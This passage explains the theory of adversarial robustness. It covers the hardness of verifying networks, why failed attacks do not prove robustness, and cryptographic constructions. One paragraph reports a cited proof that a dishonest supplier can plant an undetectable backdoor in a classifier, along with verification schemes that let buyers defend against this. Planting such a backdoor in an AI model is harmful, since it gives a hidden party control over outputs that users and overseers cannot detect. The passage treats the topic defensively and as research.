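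Computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is hard for a similar reason, because the steepest slope depends on which combination of units is active. Any connected graph whose edges have been given directions can be turned into a network with one input per edge and one ReLU unit per vertex. Each unit adds the inputs for the edges that leave its vertex and subtracts those for the edges that enter it, and the network outputs the sum of all the units. When a group of units is active, the gradient has an entry of 1 or −1 for each edge between that group and the other vertices, and 0 for every other edge. The Lipschitz constant is the greatest length this gradient can have, which is the square root of the largest number of edges that can be cut by dividing the vertices into two groups. For a triangle this is √2, but finding the best division is NP-hard for graphs in general.

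A verifier can give up exactness and compute limits on each unit's output, layer by layer. These limits are always valid but can be loose. Suppose two units always have the same value, somewhere between 0 and 1, and the network subtracts one from the other. The output is always 0, but a verifier that treats the units separately gives a range of −1 to 1. To get an exact answer, the verifier can check each combination of active and inactive units separately, because the network is linear within each one. Fifty units that could be in either state can produce up to 2^50 combinations, about a quadrillion. When the perturbation radius is small, most units may keep the same state throughout, which leaves far fewer combinations. NP-hardness therefore does not rule out verifying a particular network around a particular image.

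### Why passing tests is weaker than a proof

Engineers usually test a network with known attacks. A successful attack proves that the network is vulnerable at that input, but a failed attack does not prove that it is robust there. For example, when the interval learner has 20 training points, nearly every input is vulnerable at radius 0.2, but an attack that tries 10,000 random points has only about a 17% chance of landing in one of the learner's tiny intervals of wrong answers. An attack that follows the function's slope would do no better, because the function is flat almost everywhere. An attacker who knew how the learner worked, however, would succeed on nearly every input.

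Lange and colleagues make the same criticism of adversarial training, that it protects a network only against the attacks its developers anticipated. Lange and Vasilyan cite a proof that a dishonest supplier can plant a backdoor in a classifier, so that a tiny change to an input controls the output. Under cryptographic assumptions, a buyer can't efficiently distinguish this classifier from a clean one, even with a full description of it.

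One solution is to restrict what the supplier may deliver. Lange and Vasilyan's algorithm produces classifiers of a special form that a buyer can check without trusting the supplier. The check rejects every input at which the classifier is not robust, and it accepts most inputs if the supplier has followed the algorithm. This approach assumes that every efficient randomised algorithm has an efficient deterministic counterpart, which theorists have not proved. Without that assumption, the buyer has to do part of the construction and accept a small chance of error. Lange and colleagues also describe a recent method that takes any classifier the supplier claims is robust, and either rejects it or returns a similar one that is robust. This method works for every data distribution, but it reduces the guaranteed radius by a factor of √d.

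A failed attack is better evidence of robustness if attackers have limited computation. Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, construct a task in which every input carries a digital signature and the classifier rejects inputs with invalid signatures. An attacker who alters an input has to forge a new signature. Valid signatures for altered inputs exist, so adversarial examples do too, but finding one would mean breaking the signature scheme. In another version, the classifier must always give a label. Its robust error is almost 0 against efficient attackers and about one half against attackers with unlimited computation. This protection is hard to transfer to images of the outside world, because an object in front of a camera carries no signature. But the construction shows that the usual definition of robust error, which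 counts every adversarial example that exists, can greatly overstate the danger from real attackers.

### Are real tasks like the hard ones?

All the impossibility results above concern the worst case over tasks or networks. Each task on which efficient learners fail has one easy clue to the label, which an attacker can erase, and a code or high-dimensional noise hides the remaining evidence. Bubeck and colleagues say the most important open question is whether a similar result holds for natural distributions, and point out that there is no agreed definition of a natural distribution of images.

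People easily recognise slightly altered photographs, which suggests that a fast and fairly robust classifier exists for many images. It may still be hard to learn, as in the cryptographic task, where a fast and robust classifier also exists. Adversarial training fitted its training images robustly in Yang and colleagues' experiments, but this does not show that a classifier that is robust on new images can be learned efficiently. In the cryptographic task, a learner could fit the training strings robustly by memorising each one and its surroundings, and would still do no better than chance on new strings.

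Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images has risen greatly since 2018. In the cryptographic task, if the cryptographic assumption is true, no efficient learner could have made such progress with any feasible amount of data. Classifying small photographs robustly is therefore not hard in that extreme sense, though eliminating the remaining errors could be. The worst-case hardness of checking matters most when a buyer does not trust the supplier, because a dishonest supplier can deliberately choose the worst case. Engineers who train their own networks can choose designs that are easier to verify.
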